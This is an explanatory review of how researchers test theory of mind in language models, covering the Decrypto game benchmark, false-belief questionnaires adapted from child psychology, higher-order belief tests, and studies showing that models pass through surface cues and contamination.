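Lupu and colleagues formalize this reasoning. When misunderstanding and interception matter equally, Bob should rank the possible codes by *L* × (1 − *E*), where *L* is the probability that someone who took the hints literally would choose that code and *E* is the probability that Eve would. Suppose two codes both have an *L* of 0.5, but Eve would guess the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1. They score 0.2 and 0.45, so Bob should choose the second. To rank codes this way, he needs a second-order belief, an idea of what Alice believes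 about Eve's beliefs.

The researchers tried to remove other difficulties, so players need no arithmetic or spatial reasoning and don't have to follow objects around a room. The 680 possible keywords make more than 8.8 billion sets of four, so a model can't have memorized the answers as it may have done for the Sally-Anne test.

### Three questions for Eve

On every turn except the first, the researchers ask Eve three questions. In Prompt A, they ask her to guess the four keywords. In Prompt B, they reveal the keywords and ask what she thought the keywords were before the reveal. In Prompt C, they also reveal the keywords, but ask what a "second interceptor" would have thought the keywords were. Eve answers each prompt without seeing the other two, and the software then removes all three from her context so that the reveal does not affect the rest of the game.

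Lupu and colleagues count only the turns on which Eve's answer to A is wrong, because otherwise she has no false belief to report. They compare B with A to measure representational change, and C with A to measure false belief. Eve passes the weak rule if her answer to B or C is anything other than the real keywords, and the strong rule if it matches her answer to A.

In an invented game, the keywords are river, candle, passport and violin. After two turns, Eve has seen "bank" and "mouth" for the first keyword, "dinner" and "birthday" for the second, "border" for the third and "bow" for the fourth. Her answers might be scored as follows.

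| Prompt | Eve's answer | Weak rule | Strong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: guess the keywords | river, cake, fence, arrow | not scored | not scored |
| B: what did you think they were? | river, cake, wall, arrow | pass | fail |
| C: what would a second interceptor think? | river, cake, fence, arrow | pass | pass |

Eve fails the strong test of representational change because she wrote "wall" instead of "fence". If she had answered B with the real keywords, she would have failed under both rules, like the three-year-old who claims to have expected pencils.

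The researchers tested Llama 3.1-70B, GPT-4o and three reasoning models this way. The reasoning models, which produce long reasoning traces, were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, o1 at high reasoning effort, and a smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Most of the five models scored high for both abilities under the weak rule, with Llama slightly ahead of Claude and o1. Under the strong rule, no model scored above 10% for either ability.

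### The better players gave the worse answers

Llama's lead is surprising because it was not the best player. Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which human teams played against Llama 3.1-70B as Eve. They then replaced the human Bob with various models but kept the human Alice's hints and Eve's guesses, so every Bob had to interpret the same hints.

| Player in Bob's place | Games won | Average length in turns |
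|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0% | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 3.3% | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7% | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 16.7% | 6.6 |
| Original human players | 40% | 6.9 |

Claude and DeepSeek-R1 also made the most interceptions, 14 and 15 in the ten games, compared with eight for Llama 3.1-70B. Reasoning models did worse than older ones on the questions about beliefs but not in these games with people, although the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Decrypto as a task on which they do worse.

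GloVe is a set of numerical word representations, not a language model. A simple program uses it to match each hint to the most similar keyword. Two such programs with the same representations decode each other's hints almost perfectly, and as a team they outperformed every language model tested. They did far worse with a human partner. Good teamwork between identical players is therefore poor evidence of theory of mind, and the same problem affects the Hanabi scores.

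Training on false-belief stories did not help either. ExploreToM-8B, a version of Llama 3.1-8B trained on such stories, lasted 2.5 turns as Bob, half a turn less than the original.

### What the weak rule lets through

Eve can pass the weak test with "teapot, glacier, sock, trumpet". She only needs to realize that she, or the second interceptor, could not have known the keywords, and then write down something else. She can recognize ignorance without working out any particular belief, a shortcut that children may also use with Maxi.

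The rule also misses most of the effect it should detect. Suppose Eve answers B with "river, candle, passport, arrow". She has included two words she learned from the reveal in her account of what she used to think, but she still passes because the fourth word is wrong. Counting the real keywords in each answer would be more informative. Eve's original guess had one and her recollection has three. An increase like this on most turns would be good evidence of hindsight, even in a model with a perfect weak score.

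### What the strong rule demands

The strong rule has the opposite problem. A child in the Smarties task has just said "Smarties" aloud, but Eve has no record of her answer to A when she answers B, because the researchers asked the two questions separately. Her context includes her output from earlier turns, where she may have noted that keyword 2 has something to do with parties. But the question assumes that she had settled on four words, and she may never have done so.

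Eve could try to reconstruct her guess, as a child can with the Smarties tube, but "border" might suggest "fence", "wall", "country" or "frontier". She could therefore choose a different word the second time even if she fully understands that she used to believe something false.

She also has to match all four words. If a model recovered each word independently with a probability of 56%, it would recover the full list about 10% of the time (0.56⁴). A score at the top of the range Lupu and colleagues report could therefore come from a model that gets more than half of the words right.

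They interpret the low scores as poor self-consistency, and point out that the scores were low even at temperature 0, a setting that makes the model choose the most probable fragment of text each time. (Some commercial models don't offer the setting, and others still vary a little with it.) But temperature 0 makes answers repeatable only when the prompt is the same. Prompt B has different wording and contains the four real keywords, so the most probable answer may differ.

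A simple control would be to ask Eve to guess the keywords twice, with the question worded differently each time and no reveal. If her two lists agreed on only 10% of turns, a strong score of 10% would show only that her guesses are unstable, not whether she understands that beliefs change. If they agreed on 80%, the reveal would be the likely cause of the low score.

Work on self-prediction gives another reason to expect low scores. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well models predict their own behaviour in evaluations. Even when a model saw the exact questions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at only 0.24. When it was given a record of its past behaviour instead, the correlation was 0.19, while a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 using the same record. A model may therefore have no special access to its own earlier guess. A researcher could test this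 in Decrypto by asking an outside model to predict Eve's answer to A.

Another problem with prompt C is that nobody plays the second interceptor. The answer key is Eve's own guess, so she gets full marks for projection, that is, for assuming that another player would think exactly as she does. An Eve who reasoned that someone else might take "bow" to mean ribbon would fail, even though her answer is sensible. The researchers could fix this by having another model answer prompt A and using its guess as the ground truth.

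### Alice predicts Eve's guess

A separate test avoids this difficulty because Eve actually makes a guess. It adapts Jean Piaget's three-mountain problem, in which a child must work out what a scene looks like from someone else's position. After Alice gives her hints, the researchers ask her to predict which code Eve will choose. Eve intercepted the code on about 52% of turns, but every model except Llama predicted an interception on nearly every turn.

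Llama was nevertheless less accurate than the others at predicting Eve's guess. This can happen because an Alice who always names her own code is right whenever Eve intercepts it, and so scores about 52% without considering Eve at all. Lupu and colleagues therefore also report how often Alice expects an interception, which exposes this habit.

The first turn is the clearest case because Eve has no earlier hints and can only guess among the 24 possible codes. In one game, the keywords were hill, library, material and marriage, and Alice's code was 1-4-3. Llama, playing Alice with the hints "slope", "wedding" and "fabric", reasoned that Eve would have to guess at random and predicted 2-3-4. Claude listed the four keywords among the things Eve knew and predicted 1-4-3.

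Claude's mistake is visible in its written reasoning. The predicted code alone would prove little, because the prompt requires Alice to name one and, if Eve guesses at random, 1-4-3 is as likely as 2-3-4. o1 made a similar mistake even after a reminder that Eve did not know the keywords. It predicted that Eve would think of hill, marriage and material and then turn them into digits "in some consistent numbering system". But even if Eve guessed all three words, she could not know that marriage was number 4.

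Lupu and colleagues call this a double failure, because an Alice who expects Eve to guess the code should have chosen different hints. An interception is occasionally harmless, as on the last turn if Eve has not yet intercepted a code, but that can't explain why Alice predicts one on nearly every turn. This test provides better evidence of a failure to take another's perspective than the strong rule does. But it also requires the model to understand the prompt, which Llama 3.1-8B could not do.

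### Did reasoning make the models worse?

Lupu and colleagues suggest that the training of reasoning models may be to blame. Developers train these models on problems with answers that a computer can check, which may teach them always to give a definite answer, even when the right response is that Eve can't know. The researchers have not tested this explanation, and one result counts against it, because GPT-4o also predicted constant interceptions and is not a reasoning model. The difference is not simply between old and new models either, since GPT-4o came out two months before Llama 3.1. The finding depends heavily on one model, Llama 3.1-70B, which did well for reasons nobody has identified.

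Other comparisons give conflicting results on whether reasoning helps. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better on theory-of-mind tests than non-reasoning counterparts such as DeepSeek-V3, and that limiting the length of their reasoning improved their scores. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reached a conclusion more favourable to reasoning, using established psychological tests and altered versions of them.

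The version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 repeats that reasoning models do worse, and compares the gaps in the models' abilities with those of children under five. Its abstract names no newer models, and the models in the 2025 experiments are now several generations old. More recently, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reran FANToM, a test of belief tracking in conversations, on a sample of 174 of its 870 question sets. As its title indicates, newer models had not caught up with people. But FANToM has no questions about a model's own earlier guess, so the rerun doesn't show how these models would answer prompt B.

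### Recovering a belief that someone else has given up

The instability that makes the strong rule hard to interpret disappears if the question concerns another person's earlier belief and the evidence for it is still in the text. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) built such a test, DToM-Track, in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*. They had two copies of a Llama model hold conversations in which someone changes their mind at a planned point. For example, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings for his anniversary dinner, then learns on turn 4 that it requires 24 hours' notice. Before speaking, each copy wrote down its thoughts, which its partner could not see, and the researchers used these to write the questions and the answer key.

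Six other models then read the conversations and answered four-option multiple-choice questions. On average, they answered correctly 63.9% of the time when asked what someone believed after the change, but only 27.7% of the time when asked what that person had believed before it. They correctly answered 44.7% of false-belief questions and 67.5% of questions about when the change happened, though the researchers had told the agents to use phrases such as "Actually" and "Wait" at these points, which may have revealed the timing.

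| Model | Belief before the change | Belief after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 15.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 12.1% | 57.9% |
| Ministral-14B | 30.0% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.6% | 68.5% |
| Mistral Large | 40.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 40.9% | 71.3% |

The average of 27.7% is close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the two smallest models did much worse than chance, so something must have drawn them to a wrong answer. It was probably the new belief, which is one of the options for the question about the old belief in the published example. If so, these models made the same mistake as three-year-olds and reported what Alex believes now. Counting which wrong options they chose would show whether they did.

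Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difficulty to recency bias and interference, in which newer information dominates older information and disrupts its recall. In people these are effects on memory, but the models had the whole conversation in their input. They may have given more weight to the later statement, or the earlier belief may have been harder to infer. The instructions required the agent to signal its new belief openly when its belief changed, whereas Alex may only have hinted at the old one by asking for a table tonight. A researcher could separate these explanations by having the characters state both beliefs equally plainly and varying how much conversation comes between the two statements.

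Nguyen and colleagues also argue that the problem comes from how models represent and retrieve beliefs over time, not from their size, because the gap persists in larger models. But it shrinks from 46 percentage points in Llama 3.1-8B to 30 in Llama 3.3-70B and 26 in Mistral Large. All six models are small or old by current standards, and this trend gives little reason to expect the same gap in much stronger ones. It is also not known how people would do on these questions, and the researchers leave that comparison to future work.

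## Child psychology tests given to models as written questionnaires

Researchers give the classic child tests to language models as questionnaires partly because decades of human scores are available for comparison. Nguyen and colleagues had no human scores to compare with those of their models.

### From dolls to text

A child in the Sally–Anne task watches the marble move and can answer by pointing. The written version for a language model has to describe everything the child would see, including who is in the room and whether the lid is closed, without revealing what the character believes.

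*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023; revised version published in *PNAS*, 2024) contains the best-known set of such items. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks, so that they could not have been in the models' training data. Half follow the pattern of the Smarties tube and half that of Maxi's chocolate. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag, reads the label and does not look inside. The story mentions popcorn and chocolate equally often, so repeating the more common word does not help a model.

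Kosinski gave the models unfinished sentences to complete instead of questions. In one, Sam opens the bag and can see that it is full of something the model has to name, which serves as the reality question. In the other, she phones a friend to say that she has just found a bag full of something, and the model's next word shows the belief it attributes to her. This format suited older models, which could only continue a text, and it let a computer mark most answers from the first word. People had to check the rest, and some answers counted as wrong were not clearly wrong. In one such answer, a detective believes that a container holds "valuable evidence" rather than bullets or pills.

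Ordinary questions produce more varied answers, which someone then has to sort. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (2024) asked models the question about Maxi. It counted "cupboard" as a success and "drawer" as a failure, and put "I don't know!" and "in the kitchen" in separate categories. It calculated the proportion of correct answers from the successes and failures alone, so a model could repeatedly avoid the question without lowering its score.

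Each of Kosinski's tasks also has three true-belief controls, shown here for Sam's story.

| Version | What happens to Sam | Correct word in the phone call |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | She reads the "chocolate" label and does not look inside | chocolate |
| Open container | She looks inside, then reads the "chocolate" label | popcorn |
| Correct label | She reads a "popcorn" label and does not look inside | popcorn |
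| Informed protagonist | She reads the "chocolate" label, but a cousin tells her it is popcorn and she believes it | popcorn |

A model that always repeats the label fails two of the controls, and one that always assumes Sam is wrong fails all three. Kosinski also made a reversed version of each of the four stories by swapping popcorn and chocolate, in case a model tends to write "chocolate" in any story about a bag.

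### Sixteen right answers out of sixteen

Each task had eight versions with two unfinished sentences each, and a model solved the task only if it got all 16 prompts right. It saw each prompt without its earlier answers. A model that guessed between the two words every time would solve one task in 65,536 (2¹⁶). A model that got 90% of the prompts right, with independent errors, would solve only 18.5% of the tasks (0.9¹⁶). If a model always got the real contents or location right, only the eight belief prompts would matter. It would then solve 43% of the tasks with 90% accuracy on those prompts, and one in 256 by guessing.

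Kosinski tested 11 models. The smaller and older ones solved none of the tasks, and a January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 5%. The November 2022 version (davinci-003) and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 each solved 20%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, which Kosinski equated with the performance of six-year-olds. It did much better on Smarties-type tasks (90%) than on Maxi-type tasks (60%).

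The all-or-nothing rule magnifies differences between models. If errors were independent, a model that solves 20% of the tasks would get about 90% of single prompts right, and one that solves 75% would get about 98% right. Real errors probably cluster, since a model that misreads a story may miss several of its prompts, which would make both figures lower. Even so, the models may have differed less in their accuracy on single prompts than in their scores of 20% and 75%.

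The rule also complicates one of Kosinski's arguments. Davinci-003 solved 60% of the tasks without the true-belief controls and 20% of the same tasks with them. Kosinski links the drop to shortcuts, such as assuming that the character is always wrong. But the controls also raised the number of prompts per task from four to 16. If the new prompts were as easy as the old ones and errors were independent, the score would still fall from 60% to about 13% (0.6⁴). The drop alone therefore cannot show that davinci-003 relied on a shortcut. Separate scores for the false-belief and true-belief stories would be better evidence.

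### Irony, hints and white lies

False belief is one part of theory of mind. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave models five tests, covering false belief, irony, hints, faux pas and the Strange Stories. In the hinting test, the respondent must work out what a speaker wants from an indirect remark. The researchers ran each test in 15 separate chats per model and gave it to about 50 adults. They also wrote new items for every previously published test. The table shows how the models compared with the adults on the original items.

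| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Near-perfect, like the adults | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
| Strange Stories | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Worse | Better |

The false-belief test was too easy to distinguish the models from one another or from the adults. On the faux pas test, LLaMA2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, outscored the adults even though it was otherwise the weakest of the three models, while GPT-4 scored below them. Follow-up experiments showed that both scores were largely due to response biases, and GPT-4 scored perfectly once the researchers reworded the question.

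GPT-4 did about as well on the new items as on the old ones, so it had not simply memorized the published wording. The comparison with people is less secure, because the scores from fifteen chats vary with one model's answers, whereas the scores of 50 adults vary because the adults differ. The models also answered all the items of a test in a single chat, so earlier items could affect later ones. GPT-3.5 made more errors early in the irony test than towards the end.

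### Eleven models and two groups of schoolchildren

For *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues tested children instead of relying on published scores. The younger group, 37 children aged seven and eight, took first- and second-order Sally–Anne tests and seven Strange Stories. The older group, 36 children aged nine and ten, took the Imposing Memory test, which has two longer stories followed by true-or-false statements. Some statements concern only facts, while others nest one mental state inside another, as in "Helen thought Sam did not believe that she knew" where the shop was.

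The researchers gave the same tests to 11 models. Four were base models, which have learned only to continue text, and seven had further training to follow instructions. For the Sally–Anne tests and the Strange Stories, they used the original items, versions with new names and objects, and entirely new stories that kept only the underlying idea. Respondents also had to explain their answers. A correct answer to "Where will Sally look?" earned one point, and two raters awarded up to two more for the answer to "Why?".

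No base model reached the children's average across the tests, even though the researchers supplied the correct location before asking these models why Sally would look there. The largest instruction-trained models did better, and GPT-4 scored well above all the others. On second-order belief, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored substantially below the children when the story was entirely new. On the Strange Stories, the larger instruction-trained models did almost as well with new stories as with the originals. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that books and online forums contain many examples of sarcasm and white lies to learn from, but fewer of the reasoning about people and places that Sally's story requires.

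Davinci-003, which had completed many of Kosinski's false-belief stories correctly, did badly on the Sally–Anne tests in this study. The researchers think this is because they asked it open questions, whereas Kosinski had it finish sentences.

### I think that you think that she thinks

In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) used deeper nesting and compared models with adults. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words with three to five characters each. Every story has ten true-or-false statements about mental states and ten about facts, matched in complexity. Half the statements of each kind are true, so LaMDA, an early Google model that answered "true" to everything, scored only 50%.

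The team counts the respondent's own thought as the first order, so its numbers are one higher than usual. Its second order is a first-order belief in the Maxi sense, and its sixth order is a fifth-order belief. British participants gave 29,259 responses, each to a single statement. The team tested the models in 2023 and early 2024, and took whichever of "true" and "false" a model gave the higher probability as its answer.

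| Order, as Street and colleagues count | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| 6 | 93% | 71% | 82% |
| All orders | 89% | 84% | 90% |

Flan-PaLM is a version of Google's PaLM with instruction training. The original PaLM, which is the same size, scored 59%. All the respondents with good scores did better on the factual statements, where GPT-4 scored 94% and the adults 97.5%, so some of the difficulty comes from reasoning about mental states.

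The abstract reports that GPT-4 exceeded adults at the sixth order. GPT-4 gave 52 correct answers out of 56 and adults gave 46, but the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's own test. The 56 answers also come from only 14 statements, each presented in four ways.

Street and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the majority answer of roughly 50 adults on each statement. The majority is often right even when many individuals are wrong, so a typical adult may well have scored lower than 90%. At the sixth order, the majority disagreed with the answer key on ten of 56 statements. Either most readers got these statements wrong or the key is open to dispute.

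### How newer models do

All of these scores are now out of date. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, did almost perfectly on a false-belief task described in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026). The task comes from Birch and Bloom (2007), who asked adults how likely a character was to look in each of several containers for an object that somebody had moved. People who know where the object is tend to let this knowledge affect their estimates, a bias called the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 showed no sign of the bias, putting the probability of the correct container at about 100% in every condition and at every level of reasoning effort. GPT-4o was erratic. It gave the correct container 43% when it was not told where the object had gone and about 77% when it was, the reverse of the human pattern.

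GPT-5's answers match the answer key more closely than people's do, but that does not make them more humanlike. A person who returns to a room and finds the containers rearranged might reasonably try a different one, and an estimate of 100% rules out that possibility.

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Ian de Haan, Van Duijn and a colleague from the 2023 study gave that study's tests to reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Grok-4, and ran Claude with its reasoning switched on and off. They also wrote new altered stories, because the published ones might have been in the training data. The reasoning models coped better with changes to the wording and the story. The researchers attribute this to the models finding the solution more reliably, and doubt that they have acquired a new way of reasoning about minds. The scores are not strictly comparable with those from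 2023, because a visible reasoning trace now counted as the explanation instead of an answer to "Why?".

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 small open models on 192 short passages that end with a sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the". They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two possible locations. On average, the models favoured the right one 56.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the best model reached 74.5%. The 613 people who completed such a passage were right 82.7% of the time. The models' accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and none could reason before answering, so their scores do not conflict with GPT-5's.

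### What "the level of a six-year-old" means

Ages make these scores easy to grasp, but the age assigned to a model depends on the test's design. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, an early version of the paper from March 2023, reported that the January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 70% of the tasks, like a six-year-old. Kosinski later revised the stories and added the controls, and under the final rules the same model solved 5%. The same changes moved davinci-003 from the level of a nine-year-old to below that of a three-year-old.

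Old estimates of the models' mental ages are still cited. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-3.5 at the level of a nine-year-old and GPT-4 at that of a child of six or seven. The two ages come from different tests, so a reader who compares them could wrongly conclude that the newer model was worse.

The final comparison, between models and children, also uses scores that aren't equivalent. The children's figures come from studies pooled by Wellman and colleagues, in which a guess is right half the time, whereas a model that guesses solves almost none of Kosinski's tasks. Kosinski acknowledges that this scoring rule is stricter than those in most human studies. If the adults tested by Trott and colleagues were right 82.7% of the time on each of the eight belief prompts, independently, and never made a mistake about the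 facts, they would get all eight right, and so solve the task, 22% of the time (0.827⁸). In Kosinski's comparison, that score would place them level with davinci-003 and below the average three-year-old.

A human norm can also be too low. The seven- and eight-year-olds in van Duijn's study averaged only 0.45 out of 1 on the first-order Sally–Anne test, which most children of that age pass when it is acted out with dolls. They had to read the story on a screen and type their answers, and two thirds of the marks were for the explanation. If every child had named the right place, an average of 0.45 would mean that they earned about a sixth of the marks for explaining why. A model that outscores these children may have done so by typing better explanations.

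The age at which children pass depends heavily on the test. Four-year-olds often pass the Sally–Anne task, but *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) also lists an experiment in which 15-month-old infants looked longer when an actor behaved inconsistently with her belief. Saying that a model has reached a certain age means little without naming the test and describing how the children took it.

Age norms are informative for children because many abilities develop together. A teacher who hears that a pupil has the understanding of a six-year-old can guess a good deal about the pupil's memory, attention and conversation. These abilities aren't linked in the same way in a model, which may write excellent legal prose and fail a simple false-belief question. The order of difficulty also differs for models, so no single age fits their results. The children's scores fell as the Strange Stories became harder,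 while those of most models fell much less, and GPT-4 did better on Street and colleagues' sixth-order questions than on their fourth-order ones.

Strachan and colleagues suggest why false belief in particular might be easier for a model. People find it hard to set aside what they know about the marble when they answer for Sally. A model with no viewpoint of its own in the scene may have nothing to set aside. GPT-5's lack of the curse of knowledge fits this idea, though GPT-4o's odd estimates show that a model without a human bias can still answer incorrectly.

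*Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* found that models adjust their performance to the persona they simulate, so a model's apparent age can depend on the role it plays. A model playing a small child may therefore answer the question about Maxi wrongly because it is imitating the child well.

### From an emergent ability to doubts about the tests

Kosinski proposes that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning to predict text, since human writing is full of people with mistaken beliefs. He does not see earlier exposure to similar stories as an objection, because children also learn about minds from stories. He also argues that a model that had memorized some solutions would still need something like theory of mind to adapt them to the controls and reversals. He does not say whether GPT-4 has theory of mind, and argues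 that for practical purposes it matters little whether a machine has it or only behaves as if it did.

Across the 11 models, scores on the two types of task had a correlation of 0.98. Kosinski takes this as a sign that a single ability lies behind both, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, which differ enormously in almost everything. Scores on unrelated skills, such as arithmetic and French, might well rise together across the same range.

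The other teams are more cautious. Street and colleagues think GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM have some abilities that go beyond superficial statistics, but decline to call them theory of mind. Van Duijn and colleagues compare instruction training with how children learn to cooperate in conversation, where adults reward them for considering the listener. Strachan and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour is consistent with that of people reasoning about minds, but warn that the process behind it may be quite different.

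In the *Peer Review Information* that Nature Human Behaviour published with Strachan's paper, two referees disagreed about what the results showed. One thought the experiments conclusively demonstrated human-level theory of mind in GPT-4. Another thought the false-belief items proved little, because even the new ones kept the plot of the Sally–Anne story. The new names and objects rule out memorized sentences, but the model could still have memorized the plot.

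Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, make the same objection to Kosinski. They suspect that developers may have trained newer models on such tasks, but they infer this from the sudden jump in scores, not from knowledge of the training. They argue that success on isolated tests is insufficient and that researchers should gather many kinds of evidence, as they do with animals. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, also doubt that a test valid for people is automatically valid for a model, but they consider it equally hasty to dismiss everything models do as memorization. Pang and colleagues propose tasks with an entirely unfamiliar structure, as well as stories that resemble false-belief tasks but contain no false belief, for instance because the container is transparent. A model that has learned only the usual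 plot should then wrongly attribute a false belief to the character.

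## Right answers reached through surface cues

A model can give right answers for reasons unrelated to belief, and a familiar plot is only one of them. Pang and colleagues' transparent container is meant to expose reliance on a familiar plot, but a control that blocks one shortcut may leave another open.

### Four routes to the right answer

The simplest way for a model to reach the right answer is to have memorized it. The Sally–Anne story is widely available online, so a model can complete "Sally will look for her marble in the" with "basket" from memory. Researchers call it contamination when test items, or near copies of them, end up in a model's training data. Outsiders can rarely check for it directly, because the developers of closed models seldom publish what they train on. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tried an indirect check with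 SocialIQa, a collection of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. Its creators keep a second set of test questions secret, so a model that had memorized the public set should do better on it than on the secret set. The researchers found no significant difference for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but they call the result inconclusive.

A model can also learn the usual plot of a false-belief story without memorizing its wording. In one example from Shapira and colleagues, Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B while Natalie is still in the room. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she had not seen the move. In a version where Natalie leaves the room before the move, ChatGPT gave the same answer, which was then correct. That version alone would suggest that ChatGPT understands false belief.

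A model can also reach the right answer through ordinary associations. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, imagine that Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. Anne will look in the kitchen, but a model could give that answer merely because people keep forks there.

The fourth route is training on items that a model has already failed. Suppose a researcher types a new story into a chatbot, the chatbot answers a question about it wrongly, and the company later trains on that story. The updated chatbot then gets it right. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and compare it to a multiplication program that consists of a table of answers. Each time the program fails, someone adds the missing entry, so it fails less often but still can't multiply numbers that aren't in the table. Writing new items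 avoids ordinary contamination, but here it works only until the company trains on those items too. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing models that anyone can download, since a downloaded copy does not change.

### The transparent bag

The best-known attempt to expose such shortcuts altered Kosinski's story about Sam, who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 had given a 99% probability that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate, the right answer if she can't see inside. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made the bag transparent and added that "you can see what is inside". The probability of "chocolate" fell only to 95%.

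He made three other changes to this story and four to another of Kosinski's. In that second story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box. Given the standard version, GPT-3.5 correctly said that John thinks the cat is in the basket.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
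| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that it holds popcorn, and she believes him | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in the first one | 94% |
| The cat sits on the basket, then on the box, and John looks around the room | John thinks the cat is on the basket | 97% |
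| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is in the basket | 99% |

The last row is the strongest evidence of reliance on surface cues, because the story hardly changes. If Mark put the cat in the box, he should expect to find it there. Answering "basket" suggests that the model had learned to name the object's previous location, whoever the question is about.

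The item in which Sam can neither read nor see into the bag is less clear. She has no reason to believe that it holds popcorn, so "chocolate" is a poor answer, but there is no good one. The wording also mattered. When Ullman had the model complete "She loves eating" in the story with the transparent bag, it favoured popcorn (58%) over chocolate (36%). He had originally reported a failure here too, and traced the discrepancy to an accidental double space in his prompt. If a stray space can reverse an answer, the result from a single story is not very reliable, whether it is a pass or a failure.

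Some of the errors persisted when Ullman altered the stories further, for instance by having John look carefully around the room with the transparent containers, or by having the cat's tail stick out of an opaque box. He tested only one model on a few stories, but argues that this was enough. If a program gets a hundred simple multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody would average the results and call it 99% successful, because the failure suggests that it never learned a general method. This is a good argument against a claim of robust ability, but weaker evidence that the model tracked no beliefs at all, since a person can know how to multiply and still make mistakes with large numbers.

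### From a few stories to six datasets

Shapira and colleagues tested whether such failures were common by giving 15 models questions from up to six datasets and comparing their scores with the score from always giving the most frequent answer. The title of their paper refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner.

| Dataset | What it asks | GPT-4 | Most frequent answer |
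|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle COPA | Why shapes in a short story act as they do | 94% | 52% |
| SocialIQa | Motives and reactions in everyday situations | 79% | 36% |
| ToMi | Computer-generated stories of the Sally–Anne type | 70% | 56% |
| Epistemic reasoning | What follows from sentences such as "John knows that Ann thinks ..." | 43% | 63% |
| FauxPas-EAI | Questions about stories with and without a faux pas | 74% | 55% |
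| Adv-CSFB | Kosinski's stories, with true-belief and altered versions | 75% | not given |

On the faux pas stories, GPT-4 answered all four questions correctly in only 27% of cases, slightly below the 30% achieved by always giving the most frequent answers. The models generally did best on the oldest datasets, possibly because researchers made later ones harder or because the older ones had more time to enter the training data. Exposure to test data does not guarantee a good score, however. OpenAI acknowledged that some test data from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, had got into GPT-4's training, but on BIG-bench's epistemic-reasoning questions GPT-4 still scored worse than a respondent who ignored the questions.

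Adv-CSFB, which the researchers created for this study, tests the shortcuts more directly. In its unexpected-transfer stories, GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the standard false-belief questions correctly, and 83.3% when someone told the character about the move. It scored 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when objects were placed *on* things instead of *in* them.

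These five categories contain only 73 transfer examples in total, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But guessing would score about 50%, so GPT-4 must have consistently chosen the wrong place in the categories where it scored zero.

An older model, davinci-002, scored 66.7% on the transparent containers and 71.4% on the change from "in" to "on", but it did not necessarily understand more. In both alterations the character can see the object, so a model can answer correctly by simply naming the object's real location, as a three-year-old who fails the standard task would. Because the altered stories can also be passed by a shortcut, only a respondent who passes both the standard and the altered versions deserves credit.

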